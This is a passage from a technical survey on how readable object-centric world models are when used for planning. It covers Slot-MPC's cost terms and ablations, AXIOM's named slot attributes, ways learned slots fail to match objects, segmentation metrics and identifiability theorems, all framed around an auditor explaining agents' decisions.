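Slot encoders can learn the separation without such labels. *Invariant Slot Attention* (2023) gives each slot its own position, orientation and scale as well as an appearance vector. A planner built on it could report a position term and an appearance term for each object, but the position term would need checking. In *GeoCo-SAVi*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the stated position in such a model can miss the centre of the object that the decoder draws, and that swapping in another object's appearance can move or resize the drawn object. They added training losses that tie the stated position to the drawn object, which cut the position error by nearly 90% on a dataset of simple moving shapes.

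A badly parsed goal image is harder to notice, because every term in the cost measures distance to a goal slot and none measures whether that slot is correct. If SAVi merges a pressed button with the gripper pressing it, one goal slot represents both objects, another may represent part of the background, and the planner steers towards this arrangement. This risk seems higher for goal images than for ordinary frames, because goal images typically show objects in contact, such as a gripper on a button or one block on another, and SAVi has no earlier frames to help it tell them apart. The goal slots don't change during an episode, so the auditor can check for this error by decoding them once before the arm moves.

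### Masks are easier to read and work less well

Comparing the slots' masks could make the cost easier to interpret, since a person can see how far apart two outlines are. Spieler and colleagues tried this, along with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two slot vectors and ignores their lengths. Each figure is the success rate over 50 episodes.

| Cost | Button Press | Lever Pull | Stack | Square |
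|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between slots | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Cosine similarity of slots | 64% | 52% | 44% | 22% |
| Squared distance between masks | 58% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

Stack and Square run in robosuite, another collection of simulated arm tasks. In Stack the arm puts one block on another, and in Square it places a square nut on a rod. Masks do clearly worse on both.

This is because a mask cost adds up differences pixel by pixel, so an object counts in proportion to the pixels it affects. For example, if an arm 60 pixels tall and 10 wide is predicted one pixel too far to the side, its mask is wrong at 120 pixels, 60 on each edge. If a block of 5 by 5 pixels is predicted in an entirely wrong place, its mask is wrong at only 50 pixels, 25 where it is and 25 where it should be. Moving the arm by one pixel therefore lowers the cost more than putting the block where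 it belongs. The background mask widens this gap because it is also wrong wherever an object's outline is wrong.

An overlap-based measure, like the one in OP3's second task, reduces the bias. It gives the misplaced block the maximum error of 1 and the shifted arm an error of about 0.18. Spieler and colleagues still prefer to compare slots because the predictor also learns in slot space. A slot has 128 numbers whether it holds a small block or the whole background, so an object's size does not directly determine its weight.

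With the mask cost, the planner did worse on Stack and Square than the policy does without planning (36% and 18%). The differences are small for 50 episodes, but the mask cost, though more readable, may have hurt performance. Cosine similarity looks like a better compromise. If each term is written as one minus the similarity, it lies between 0 and 2, so a single slot cannot dominate the total merely because its vector is long. The success rates are also practically the same.

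### How much comes from the policy

Spieler and colleagues compared the full system with DINO-WM, Dreamer-v3 and goal-conditioned behaviour cloning. Dreamer-v3 learns a policy from rewards by trial and error in the simulator. Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning imitates recorded actions, given a goal image. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals for 50 episodes.

| System | Button Press | Lever Pull | Stack | Square |
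|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64% (50–76) | 52% (39–65) | 42% (29–56) | 22% (13–35) |
| Dreamer-v3 | 64% (50–76) | 56% (42–69) | 30% (19–44) | 0% (0–7) |
| Behaviour cloning | 54% (40–67) | 10% (4–21) | 30% (19–44) | 0% (0–7) |
| DINO-WM | 0% (0–7) | 0% (0–7) | 0% (0–7) | 0% (0–7) |

DINO-WM's scores of zero are not decisive evidence for slots, because DINO-WM also has no policy to start from and searches by sampling. Slot-MPC does hardly any better when it searches by sampling, even with suggestions from its policy, so the ablations are more informative.

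| Variant of Slot-MPC | Button Press | Lever Pull | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Policy alone, no planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Planning from zero actions, no policy | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling instead of gradients | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Single-vector latent instead of slots | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |

On the two Meta-World tasks, planning does not improve the policy's success rate. In 50 episodes per task, it adds three successes on Stack and two on Square. The confidence interval for the policy alone on Stack is about 24% to 50%, which includes the full system's 42%. Spieler and colleagues regard the improvement on the robosuite tasks as notable, and it may be real, but 50 episodes are too few to tell. Hara and Suzuki used 2,000 paired trials to establish gains of 3 to 5 points.

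The single-vector variant replaces SAVi with an ordinary image autoencoder and leaves the other parts unchanged. Slots make little difference on the Meta-World tasks and a large one on Stack and Square. The slot-based policy reaches 36% on Stack without the object-wise cost, 16 points above the complete single-vector system. On Square the gap is 14 points. Most of the benefit of slots on these two tasks therefore seems to come from giving the policy better inputs rather than from the cost, unless planning in the single-vector model made its policy worse, which the ablation can't rule out.

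The faithfulness of an explanation depends heavily on whether it accounts for the policy. Suppose an auditor reads the four cost terms and reports that the arm moved left to bring the button closer to its goal state. If the policy had already proposed that movement, the auditor has identified a minor influence and missed the main one.

It is uncertain how minor the cost's influence is. With a step size of 0.001 and three adjustments, moving an action by 0.1 takes an average gradient of about 33, which suggests that the corrections are small. But the variant without a policy starts from zero actions, so all its movement comes from the gradient, and it still presses the button in 32% of episodes. If it used the same settings, the corrections can be large. Success rates could also be equal even if the actions differed in the same episodes. Logging the action before and after the three adjustments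 (a₀ and a₃) at every step, and calculating the distance between them, would measure the influence directly.

### Why the cost leaves so much to the policy

Part of the explanation is probably that the goal is too far away. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested planners with five-step rollouts on sixteen Meta-World tasks. They replaced the learned model with the simulator, so that predictions were perfect, and scored plans by the true distances of the hand and the objects to their targets. The success rate still fell from 92% to 41% when the goal was twenty steps ahead instead of five.

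Their cost had physical units and separate objects, as an auditor would want, but it still gave poor guidance. To grasp an object, a gripper may first have to make a move that increases the distance to the goal, and a short rollout ends before the benefit appears. Many candidates also end up at about the same distance from a remote goal. Slot-MPC predicts eight steps on Meta-World, while expert demonstrations of these tasks take 16 to 53 steps, each covering two actions. For most of an episode, its goal image probably lies well beyond the end of the rollout, so something else has to supply the general direction.

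*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) traces the problem to the assumption that a smaller latent distance means progress, and lists many attempted fixes. A planner needs an estimate of how many steps remain, so distance in centimetres is not ideal either. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared three planning objectives for one latent world model. The one that tracked spatial distance almost perfectly led to 88% success, while another that tracked it less closely led to 98%.

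A learned critic can provide such an estimate. In a navigation task with two rooms and a doorway, Sommer and Schilling found that a cross-entropy planner reached goals 100 steps away in 13% of trials using latent distance and in 73% using a critic. But an auditor would lose the per-object terms, because the critic takes in the whole latent state and outputs one number, which doesn't split by object unless someone designs it to. Better planning objectives may make the cost harder to read, and simple object-wise distances may remain readable partly because they leave the difficult part of the decision to a policy.

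The balance between policy and planning varies between systems. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) also refines a policy's proposals with gradients, but it maximises predicted reward instead of minimising distance to a goal image. Planning raised the average success rate on Meta-World from 38% to 62% with a weak policy, but lowered success on a button-pressing task from 100% to 67% with a strong one. The 67% average and its reported spread are what three training runs would give if one of them failed completely. An auditor therefore has to measure the policy's share of the decision for each system, and perhaps for each task.

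### Separating the two influences

Slot-MPC's design makes it fairly easy to measure how much of a decision the cost explains. The policy does not receive the goal image, so an auditor can change that image without changing the policy's input. Suppose the auditor replaces a goal image of the pressed button with an image of the current scene. If the arm still presses the button, the cost did not determine that behaviour.

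For a finer test, the auditor can remove one goal slot's term from the cost and repeat the three adjustments from the same a₀. Any change in the action is due to that term. To test the policy, the auditor can edit the button's slot in the policy's input without changing the cost and see whether the proposal changes. Slots therefore help audit both the policy and the cost, as long as they are well-bound.

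### What the pictures show

The auditor can decode a plan's rollout to see what the model predicts, whatever produced the plan. In the examples Spieler and colleagues show, the slots match what a person would pick out. On Button Press, one slot holds the arm, one the button and one the background. On Stack, the gripper and the two cubes each have a slot, as do the gripper, the rod and the nut on Square. The project's website has videos of successful and failed episodes for all four tasks.

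These are selected examples, and their image scores are not very informative about objects because they compare whole predicted images with real ones. A block of 5 by 5 pixels covers 0.6% of a 64-by-64 image, so a prediction can score well with the block in the wrong place. The mask cost neglects small objects for much the same reason. At this resolution it may also be hard to see whether the gripper touches the button or stops just short of it, which decides many Meta-World episodes.

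Neither Spieler and colleagues nor anyone else has measured whether a person given the masks, the decoded rollout and the four cost terms could predict Slot-MPC's next action, or tell a failure caused by the policy from one caused by a misparsed goal.

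## AXIOM: object states with named attributes

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele et al., 2025) introduces a system that learns to play simple arcade games from screen images, without neural networks or gradient descent. The name stands for "active expanding inference with object-centric models". The system's designers decided in advance what each number in an object's state means. Unlike in Slot-MPC, an auditor can therefore name an object without decoding its state, and the numbers for position are separate from those for appearance.

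### Ten numbers per object

An AXIOM slot x contains ten numbers: two for the object's position, three for its colour, two for its velocity, two for its extent (width and height), and a counter that grows while the object is out of sight. Two fixed matrices, A and B, select the numbers that the model uses to explain the image:

Ax = (position, colour), Bx = extent.

Training cannot change these matrices. The first two numbers are a position because the model always uses them as the centre of a patch of pixels. Slots learned by a neural network don't have coordinates named in this way. Huang and colleagues found that even when a network's slots have an explicit position, the decoder may draw the object somewhere else. AXIOM has no learned decoder that could do this.

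The counter shows how long an object has gone unseen, which helps with the hidden-obstacle problem from the first section. But a slot with named attributes may still not represent a single object. If one slot covered two touching blocks of the same colour, its position would be easy to read but would fall between the blocks' actual positions.

### One bounce through four models

AXIOM is a chain of four mixture models. A mixture model treats data as coming from several clusters and computes the probability that each cluster produced a given data point. When no existing cluster fits a new data point well enough, AXIOM adds a new cluster.

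The game Impact resembles Breakout. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, with a reward of 1 for each brick destroyed and −1 when the ball gets past the paddle. Suppose the ball is falling towards the paddle. (The coordinates, velocities and probabilities in this example are invented. Coordinates run from −1 to 1, and the vertical one increases downwards.)

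The slot mixture model turns pixels into slots. Each of the 33,600 pixels has two coordinates and three colour values, and each slot is a Gaussian distribution over those five numbers, centred on the slot's position and colour. The probability that pixel n belongs to slot k is

rₙₖ = πₖ N(yₙ; Axₖ, Σₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(yₙ; Axⱼ, Σⱼ),

where yₙ is the pixel, πₖ the slot's overall weight and Σₖ its spread, which includes the extent. As in Slot Attention, the shares for each pixel add up to one. The result is a slot for the ball at (0.10, 0.80), with velocity (0.02, 0.04), and one for the paddle at (0.12, 0.86).

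The identity mixture model then sorts objects into types by colour and extent. The ball might be type 1 and the paddle type 2. AXIOM only numbers the types, so the auditor has to name them "ball" and "paddle", which is easy to do from their colour and extent. AXIOM applies what it learns about a type to every object of that type.

AXIOM predicts motion with its transition mixture model, a library of up to 500 linear rules of the form x′ = Dx + b. For a ball with vertical position y and velocity v, the rule for falling at constant velocity could be y′ = y + v and v′ = v, and the rule for a bounce could be y′ = y − v and v′ = −v. If y is 0.80 and v is 0.04, the first rule puts the ball at 0.84 in the next frame and the second puts it at 0.76. All objects share this library, and AXIOM doesn't alter a rule after adding it.

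The recurrent mixture model predicts which rule applies. Each of its clusters describes a kind of situation: an object's type, position and velocity, the type and relative position of its nearest neighbour, the player's action, and the motion rule and reward that went with them. Only objects within a set radius count as neighbours. The radius is 0.075 in the published settings, and the paddle is 0.063 from the ball. To predict, AXIOM compares the current situation with the clusters and computes

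P(rule l) = Σₘ ρₘ aₘₗ,

where ρₘ is the probability that the situation belongs to cluster m, and aₘₗ the probability of rule l in that cluster. Suppose that the situation belongs with probability 0.9 to a cluster for balls just above the paddle, where 95% bounce, and with probability 0.1 to a cluster for balls in open air, where 5% do. The model then predicts a bounce with a probability of 0.86. It predicts the reward from the same clusters.

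An auditor can therefore see why the model expects the ball to turn by reading the conditions of a specific cluster. *AXIOM*, an article on VERSES's website, states that the system can learn such a bounce from a single example.

Every 500 frames, AXIOM also merges pairs of situation clusters when doing so doesn't worsen its predictions of reward and motion. This can turn many separate records of a ball lost at the bottom of the screen into one general rule. The auditor then has fewer clusters to read, which matters because there can be as many as 5,000. But a merged cluster may also cover places where no ball has ever fallen. Because AXIOM keeps learning as it plays, explaining a particular decision requires a copy of the model from that moment.

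### A score without goal objects

AXIOM has no goal image, so its planner doesn't add up distances between objects and their targets. It follows active inference, a theory with roots in neuroscience in which an agent values information as well as reward. In simplified form, the score of an action sequence is

score = Σ_τ γ^τ (r_τ + λ IG_τ),

where r_τ is the predicted reward at step τ and IG_τ the information gain, which measures how much that step would teach AXIOM about its situation clusters. A rarely visited cluster offers more to learn than a familiar one. The discount γ is 0.99, and the weight λ is 0.1. The theory speaks of minimising "expected free energy", which here amounts to choosing the sequence with the highest score.

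The planner scores 512 sequences of 32 actions, averaging each score over three sampled rollouts, and executes the first action of the best sequence. The rollouts behind an executed action already exist, so they only need to be logged. AXIOM has no policy network. Its planner draws about half of the candidate sequences from a distribution fitted to its earlier highest-scoring candidates and most of the rest at random. The score therefore explains more of the decision than the cost function does in Slot-MPC.

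Suppose moving left destroys a brick at step 20, with a discounted information gain of 0.5, and moving right loses the ball at step 12, with a gain of 2.0. The left plan scores 0.82 + 0.05 = 0.87 and the right plan scores −0.89 + 0.20 = −0.69. An auditor can attribute the choice to reward and name the predicted events and the objects involved.

The auditor can't divide the score among objects, because the reward applies to the whole screen and AXIOM stores it with every object that is moving at the time. If the paddle is moving when the ball drops past its far end, AXIOM also stores the −1 with the paddle's situation. More experience should make such coincidences matter less, but early in training the auditor may find a penalty stored with an object that didn't cause it. The published equations also don't specify how the planner combines the predictions for separate objects into one reward,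 so the auditor would have to check the public code.

Information gain can explain behaviour that looks like a mistake. In Cross, the player has to get across a busy road, and a collision brings a negative reward. Collisions are informative at first, so AXIOM seeks them out. Its total reward over 10,000 steps was −68, compared with −7 for a version without the information term, which stopped trying to cross after a few collisions. An auditor who looked only at predicted rewards might conclude that AXIOM had failed to foresee the cars. The planner computes predicted reward and information gain separately, so an auditor with a log of both would see that AXIOM sought the collisions for information.

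### Pictures of predictions and rewards

Heins and colleagues plot a 32-step rollout for one frame of Impact, using an action sequence with a high predicted reward. They take the positions and colours directly from the slots, without a decoder or probe. A second plot places the situation clusters on the screen and colours them by expected reward. Green marks reward, and a red cluster at the bottom marks the punishment for missing the ball.

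The planner predicts rewards from these same clusters, so the map shows information that the planner uses to make decisions, which a probe can't guarantee. But the map flattens the clusters to two dimensions and leaves out velocity, neighbours and actions. Not every object in the red area brings a punishment, since the paddle spends the whole game at the bottom of the screen.

The Impact plots come from a single game, and the paper includes no test of whether a person could use them to predict AXIOM's moves. The developers did make modest use of similar maps to diagnose why agents behaved as they did in Cross. In the version without information gain, the map was consistent with an agent that had collided with the lowest cars and stopped exploring. In the version without merging, each player position had its own small cluster, so rarely visited places such as the far side of the road stayed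 informative and drew the agent across.

### What happened when the colours changed

In a more demanding test, Heins and colleagues changed the games halfway through training, at step 5,000. In some runs they replaced the square sprites with circles and triangles. This had little effect, and AXIOM assigned the new shapes to the existing types. One likely reason is that AXIOM's "shape" consists only of width and height, so it represents a circle and a square of the same size almost identically.

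In other runs they changed the colours of all the objects and the background. Performance often dropped, then recovered as AXIOM learned how the recoloured objects behave. One example of what went wrong is from Explode, a game in which the player moves a bucket to catch bombs dropped by a bomber. AXIOM had formed one type each for the player, the bomb and the bomber. After the change, it created new types for the player (now blue) and the bomb (now pink), but it assigned the bomber (now yellow) to the player's old type.

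The bomber's slot could still have the right colour, size and position, so an auditor who checked only those would miss the error in its type, which helps determine how the model predicts an object's motion. Named attributes make such errors easier to find but do not prevent them.

The named attributes also allowed Heins and colleagues to repair the problem by making the identity model ignore colour and use only extent. AXIOM then assigned the correct type to all three objects in Explode, and the drop in performance disappeared. The fix did not help in Hunt, where rewards and obstacles have the same shape, or in Fruits, where fruits and rocks do.

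This is the paper's best evidence that the readable parts affect behaviour, because the developers changed a named input and performance changed as expected. Unlike an auditor, though, they knew what to look for because they had recoloured the objects themselves. An auditor might take a sudden rise in the number of types as a warning.

AXIOM's readable object states did not make it more robust than the agents it was compared with. BBF, an agent that learns without a world model, seemed unaffected by either change, possibly because it had learned little by step 5,000. But nobody could have repaired BBF by making it ignore colour, because it does not store colour as a separate number.

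### Scores over 10,000 steps

The AXIOM team compared its agent with BBF and DreamerV3 on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games the team built. DreamerV3 has a scene-level latent state. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of total reward over ten runs for eight of the games.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 |
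| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 |
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 |

AXIOM also had the highest average in Bounce and Fruits. Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well as both rivals in every game, but it came last in Drive and Cross in their results. Its lead in Impact is small relative to the variation between runs. Merging accounts for much of AXIOM's success in Hunt and Gold, the two games at the top of the table. Without it, AXIOM scored only 48 and 45 respectively.

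AXIOM's models had between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. A training run on one graphics processor took about half an hour for both AXIOM and BBF, and two and a half hours for DreamerV3.

These results concern how quickly the agents learn. In a longer run of 100,000 steps, BBF reached about the same level in Hunt that AXIOM had reached after 10,000, although in Gold both rivals levelled off below AXIOM. The rivals also received smaller images, as in their original designs. Still, using a readable model did not reduce performance in these games, as the mask-based cost seems to have reduced it in Slot-MPC.

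### The price of readability

AXIOM's results call for caution mainly because the games closely fit its assumptions. According to VERSES, objects in all ten games are single-colour shapes that move along piecewise linear paths, at most one interaction happens per frame, and any reward arrives in the same step as its cause. The company attributes AXIOM's success to this match. Heins and colleagues name the hand-engineered assumptions as the main limitation and hope later systems will infer them from data.

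Adding more hand-coded knowledge improved the scores further. In one variant, the developers tuned the interaction radius for each game instead of having the model learn how distance matters. This raised the score from −68 to −18 in Cross and from −49 to −22 in Drive, better than both competing methods.

If the assumptions fail, the model can be wrong but still easy to read. VERSES mentions that in the Atari game Kaboom, the signal for missed bombs arrives long after the misses. AXIOM would presumably associate the punishment with what the objects were doing when the signal arrived. The reward map would still be readable, but its red clusters would be in the wrong places.

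Images are another obstacle, because each slot has one average colour. A red block with a white label would probably need two slots, and a patterned towel many more. VERSES has shown a possible extension on a version of Explode with multicoloured sprites. One slot model finds the single-colour parts, and a second groups them into whole objects. VERSES published only a picture of the segmentation, without scores or planning results, so this doesn't show that whole objects would keep attributes as clear as those of their parts.

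Later work from the company leaves the question open. Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, count interpretability among the achievements of this family of models. They describe scaling as only partly achieved, say higher-dimensional environments are needed, and list safety demonstrations as future work. In an undated research overview, VERSES follows AXIOM with projects on three-dimensional scene reconstruction and robotics, but does not mention a version of AXIOM for richer images.

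Camera images would also make the attributes less reliable. In *3D-Aware Disentangled Representation for Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Mun, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that representations built from attributes such as colour, shape, size and position are prone to problems when objects hide one another or depth is ambiguous. On the table from the first section, a blue block half hidden behind the red one would look narrower to AXIOM's pixel model, and a block further from the camera would look smaller. The number for width would still be easy to read, but it would describe how wide the block appears in the image rather than its actual width.

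## When learned slots do not match objects

Even AXIOM's readable slots can each cover two objects at once. Planners with neural slot encoders are more prone to this, because their encoders are trained without labels for object boundaries.

### How each fault misleads an auditor

On the table with the red block, the blue block and the arm, suppose a planner adds up squared distances between predicted and goal slots and chooses the plan with the lowest total. (The numbers in these examples are invented.) Plan A puts the blue block on its target and leaves the red one short, which should give a total of 1.0. Plan B does the reverse and should give 1.5. If the encoder has split the red block between two slots, both slots are out of place under plan A, and each may contribute about 1.0. Plan A's total is then about 2.0, so the planner chooses plan B. An auditor who has found only one of the two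 red slots will see a term of 1.0 for plan A and won't understand the choice.

Moon and Heo (2026), in *Selective Synergistic Learning for Video Object-Centric Learning*, call the splitting of one object across several slots over-fragmentation. It arises because several slots together can reconstruct an object with less error than one. During training, their method treats slots as one object if their areas of strong attention overlap heavily. An auditor could group slots the same way and add up their terms before reporting them. This would probably miss a clean split, in which each slot attends only to its own half of the object.

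When one slot holds both blocks, a term of 1.2 could mean that the red block is out of place, that the blue one is, or that both are slightly out of place. The auditor also can't test the blue block's influence by removing its slot, because that would remove the red block too.

A slot can also include some of the background. Suppose the blue block's slot includes a strip of table, and the goal photograph shows a shadow on that strip that is no longer there. The term then stays high after the block has reached its target, and the auditor wrongly reports a misplaced block. Nazirjonov and colleagues show a mild case from a simulated robot, where the arm and its shadow share a slot, which is harmless as long as the light source stays in place.

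An auditor can look for such spillage without labelled data by comparing each slot's two masks, one from the encoder's attention and one from the decoder. Strong disagreement between them is a warning sign. According to Moon and Heo, attention masks have sharp edges but stray specks, while decoder masks are coherent but blurred at the edges. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, they measured agreement between the two at 73 for SlotContrast, a widely used encoder, and 86 for their own method.

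### Slots that trade places

Suppose slot 2 holds the red block and slot 3 the blue block, and they exchange contents at step 6 of a ten-step rollout. If the planner compares each final slot with the goal slot of the same number, it computes a large distance to the goal for both blocks even if both are on target. Hungarian matching fixes this by pairing the final slots with the goal slots by content. But an auditor who follows slot 2 through the rollout will still report that the red block jumped across the table. Decoding every step, not just the last, makes the jump visible.

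Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-State Slot Attention*, trace some of these exchanges to how Slot Attention normalizes its weights. Each slot receives a weighted mean of the image features, so its attention weights are divided by their total. Suppose the blue block disappears behind the arm, and its slot gets only 0.01 of the attention at each of 100 locations. After the division, these weights add up to 1, as they do for a slot whose object is fully visible. The slot then receives an average of the whole scene and may bind to something else.

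The paper's correction multiplies each weight by the square root of the original attention. In the example, this reduces the slot's input to a tenth of the usual amount, so the slot mostly keeps its previous contents. The slot for a visible object with attention of 0.9 loses only about 5% of its input.

They also see a conflict in using a single vector for each slot, because reconstructing the image requires the vector to change whenever the object's appearance does, while tracking the object requires it to stay the same. Their encoder therefore gives each slot two vectors, one for current appearance and one for identity. The exchanges they studied happen while an encoder processes a video. A predictor trained on the resulting slots could presumably learn to reproduce these exchanges in rollouts, where no new image would correct it.

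### Wholes, parts and things without outlines

Some divisions are wrong only for a particular task. The encoder in *SOLD* (2024) splits one robot, including parts of its gripper, across three slots. This helps when the task is to close the gripper around a small object, because the jaws have their own cost term. When the task is to get the robot out of the way, the auditor has to add up three terms, and the planner gives the robot three times the weight of a block. Putting the whole arm in one slot makes the second task easier but the first harder, because an open gripper and a closed one differ by only a few pixels, and a slight difference in the elbow can outweigh them in the arm's cost term.

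Cloth and liquids are also difficult because they have no fixed shape. A towel's centre can be in the same place whether the towel is flat or crumpled, so a readable position would tell the auditor little. If the arm folds the towel over the blue block, the block disappears from view and the towel's outline now includes a bump. When a robot pours water from a jug into two glasses, one body of water becomes three, but the number of slots stays the same. The encoder might put each glass and its contents in one slot, and then the auditor can't tell from the cost whether a glass is in the wrong place or half empty.

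A cluttered scene may have more objects than the model has slots. Scenes in MOVi-E, a set of computer-rendered videos of scanned objects, contain up to 23 objects, but Moon and Heo trained their encoder on it with 15 slots. A scene with 23 objects and a background would need 24 slots, so some objects have to share a slot or go missing. Adding slots can also cause errors, because spare slots encourage the model to split one object among several slots. On MOVi-C, which has 3 to 10 objects per scene, SlotContrast's score for separating objects fell from 74.9 with 7 slots to 61.8 with 15, while the score for Moon and Heo's method stayed between 76.9 and 79.4.

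### Two scores for slots

Researchers usually judge slots by comparing their masks with the true outlines of the objects. The score for separating objects is FG-ARI, the foreground adjusted Rand index. It leaves out all pixels that truly belong to the background and then looks at every pair of remaining pixels:

FG-ARI = (S − E) / ((T + P)/2 − E).

T is the number of pairs that lie in the same object, P is the number that lie in the same slot, and S is the number that lie in both the same object and the same slot. E is the value of S expected by chance, which is T × P divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect division scores 1 and a random one scores about 0, though most papers multiply the score by 100.

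In a 24-pixel image, two blocks cover 4 pixels each and the background covers 16. The 8 foreground pixels form 28 pairs, of which T = 12 lie within a block. If the encoder splits the red block in half, P and S are both 8 and E is 12 × 8 / 28, or about 3.4. The score is (8 − 3.4) / (10 − 3.4), or 0.70.

The other common score, mean best overlap (mBO), takes each true object's greatest overlap with any slot mask and averages these values over the objects. Overlap is the number of pixels the object and the mask share, divided by the number in at least one of them. The best overlap is 2/4 for the split red block and 4/4 for the blue block, so mBO is 0.75.

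| Division of the image | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| Each block has its own slot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red block split into halves | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Both blocks in one slot | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Blue block in the background's slot | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The last row matters most for an audit. The encoder has put the blue block in the same slot as the background, but FG-ARI is still perfect because it ignores background pixels, which leaves only the blue pixels in that slot. mBO does drop, because the slot covers 20 pixels and the block only 4 of them.

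Tran and colleagues constructed more elaborate failures of this kind. With the whole image in one slot, FG-ARI was a perfect 1.0 while mBO was 0.147. With the background broken into many pieces, FG-ARI was 0.958 and mBO was 0.770. Their model's actual output scored lower on both metrics (0.718 and 0.591). In a planner, each background piece would add a term to the cost function. *When Slots Compete* omits FG-ARI on the grounds that it favours merging objects, even though the paper's proposed method doubled the FG-ARI score on MOVi-E, from 32 to 64.

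Segmentation scores can also stay high when a model misses a small object. FG-ARI is computed over pairs of pixels, so an object's influence grows roughly with the square of its area. If an arm covers 100 pixels, a bin 50 and a cube 4, and the arm's slot also takes in the cube, FG-ARI is still 0.93. mBO gives each object the same weight and falls to 0.67, but in a scene with ten objects, missing one completely lowers it by only 0.1. Nazirjonov and colleagues met this problem on a task in which a robot has to move a small cube. The large arm was easy to segment and dominated both scores, although the robot's success depended on the cube.

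On video, researchers usually compute FG-ARI over all frames at once, as *TSA* (2026) describes, so a slot must stay with the same object to score well. If two slots separate two equal blocks perfectly in each of two frames but swap blocks between frames, FG-ARI is −0.07. mBO, as Tran and colleagues define it, uses the best slot for each frame separately, so it would still be 1.

Readers also need to check what a published mBO figure averages. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes instance-level from class-level mBO. A slot that contains two cups can get a perfect class-level score, because it covers everything that is a cup. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) averages over predicted masks instead of true objects, so an object that no slot represents might not lower the score at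 all.

All these versions evaluate only masks. A planner that compares slot vectors uses the slots' contents, which can be wrong even when the masks are perfect. The clearest evidence comes from work on when slots are guaranteed to match objects.

### When theory guarantees one slot per object

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023), Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues ask under what conditions an encoder must find the true objects without labels. They suppose that an unknown process generates each image from a list of numbers for each object, such as two for a block's position and one for its colour. They make three assumptions about this process.

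The drawing has to be smooth and reversible, so that the image determines all the numbers. It also has to be compositional, meaning that no pixel depends on more than one object. And each object must be irreducible, which roughly means that its parts share information. Mathematically, for any division of an object's pixels into groups S₁ and S₂,

rank J(S₁ ∪ S₂) < rank J(S₁) + rank J(S₂),

where J records how the pixels react to small changes in the object's numbers, and the rank counts the independent ways in which they can change. The left half of a block can change in three ways and so can the right half, but the whole block can also change in only three, because the halves move and change colour together. Two separate blocks can change in 3 + 3 = 6 ways. They are therefore two objects and not one. A puddle seems to fit this definition poorly, since one edge can spread while the other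 stays where it is.

The theorem applies to an encoder that keeps all the information in the image, outputs exactly as many numbers as the true description, and has a decoder in which each pixel depends on only one slot. Every slot of such an encoder must contain all the numbers of one object and none of any other. The proof works by counting. If a slot held the left halves of both blocks, it would need six numbers, but it has room for only three. Some of the information would have to go into another slot, so some pixels would depend on two slots, which the conditions rule out.

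Real encoders break the condition on size because their slots hold far more numbers than they need to encode a block's position and colour. Brady and colleagues tested Slot Attention and two other models on simple pictures of two to four shapes, each with five properties, using slots of 16 numbers. They could partly predict an object's properties from other objects' slots. They attribute this to the models using the spare room to store information about several objects, which the decoder ignores, so the masks still look right.

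This is a serious problem for a planner whose cost is computed from slot vectors, because the red block's term could rise when only the blue block has moved. An auditor with a simulator can test for it by moving the blue block and checking whether the red block's slot changes. Brady and colleagues' measure also tests for it. The measure takes the proportion of variance that a slot explains in its own object's properties and subtracts the highest proportion it explains in any other object's. Unlike FG-ARI and mBO, this measure would detect wrong contents in a slot whose mask is correct, but it requires the true properties of every object.

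### New combinations and hidden objects

Planners have to simulate arrangements that never occurred in training, but the theorem of Brady and colleagues assumes that all arrangements can occur. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to training data that show every state of each object but not every combination. This extension needs two additional conditions. The decoder has to be additive, meaning it draws each slot separately and adds up the pictures. The encoder has to pass a consistency check, in which researchers mix slots from two images, decode the mixture and encode the result. The encoder should return the same mixed slots.

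One experiment used Slot Attention on pictures of two shapes. The figures are the proportion of variance in each object's properties that can be predicted from its slot.

| Version of Slot Attention | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Additive decoder | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Also trained for consistency | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Also with fixed starting slots | 0.99 | 0.94 |

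An auditor who checked slots only on familiar scenes would have found nothing wrong with the standard version. Most of the improvement comes from the consistency training, which has not been shown to work in realistic scenes. There, a random mixture might contain two backgrounds and make no sense.

Occlusion makes both results harder to apply. Where the red block partly covers the blue one, the pixels along the border depend on both blocks, so the drawing process is no longer compositional. Brady and colleagues point out that reflections and translucent objects have the same effect. A completely hidden block is a worse problem because many positions of the block produce the same image, so no encoder can recover the right one from that image alone. Wiedemer and colleagues left overlapping objects out of their test images.

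The theorem requires an additive decoder. The usual slot decoder isn't additive because its softmax makes the slots compete for each pixel, which is how it can draw one object in front of another. A decoder that meets this requirement can't properly draw cluttered scenes, where an auditor would most want a guarantee.

### A perfect slot still has no labels

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorems leave two things open. The slots can come in any order, and the numbers inside each slot can go through any smooth, reversible transformation:

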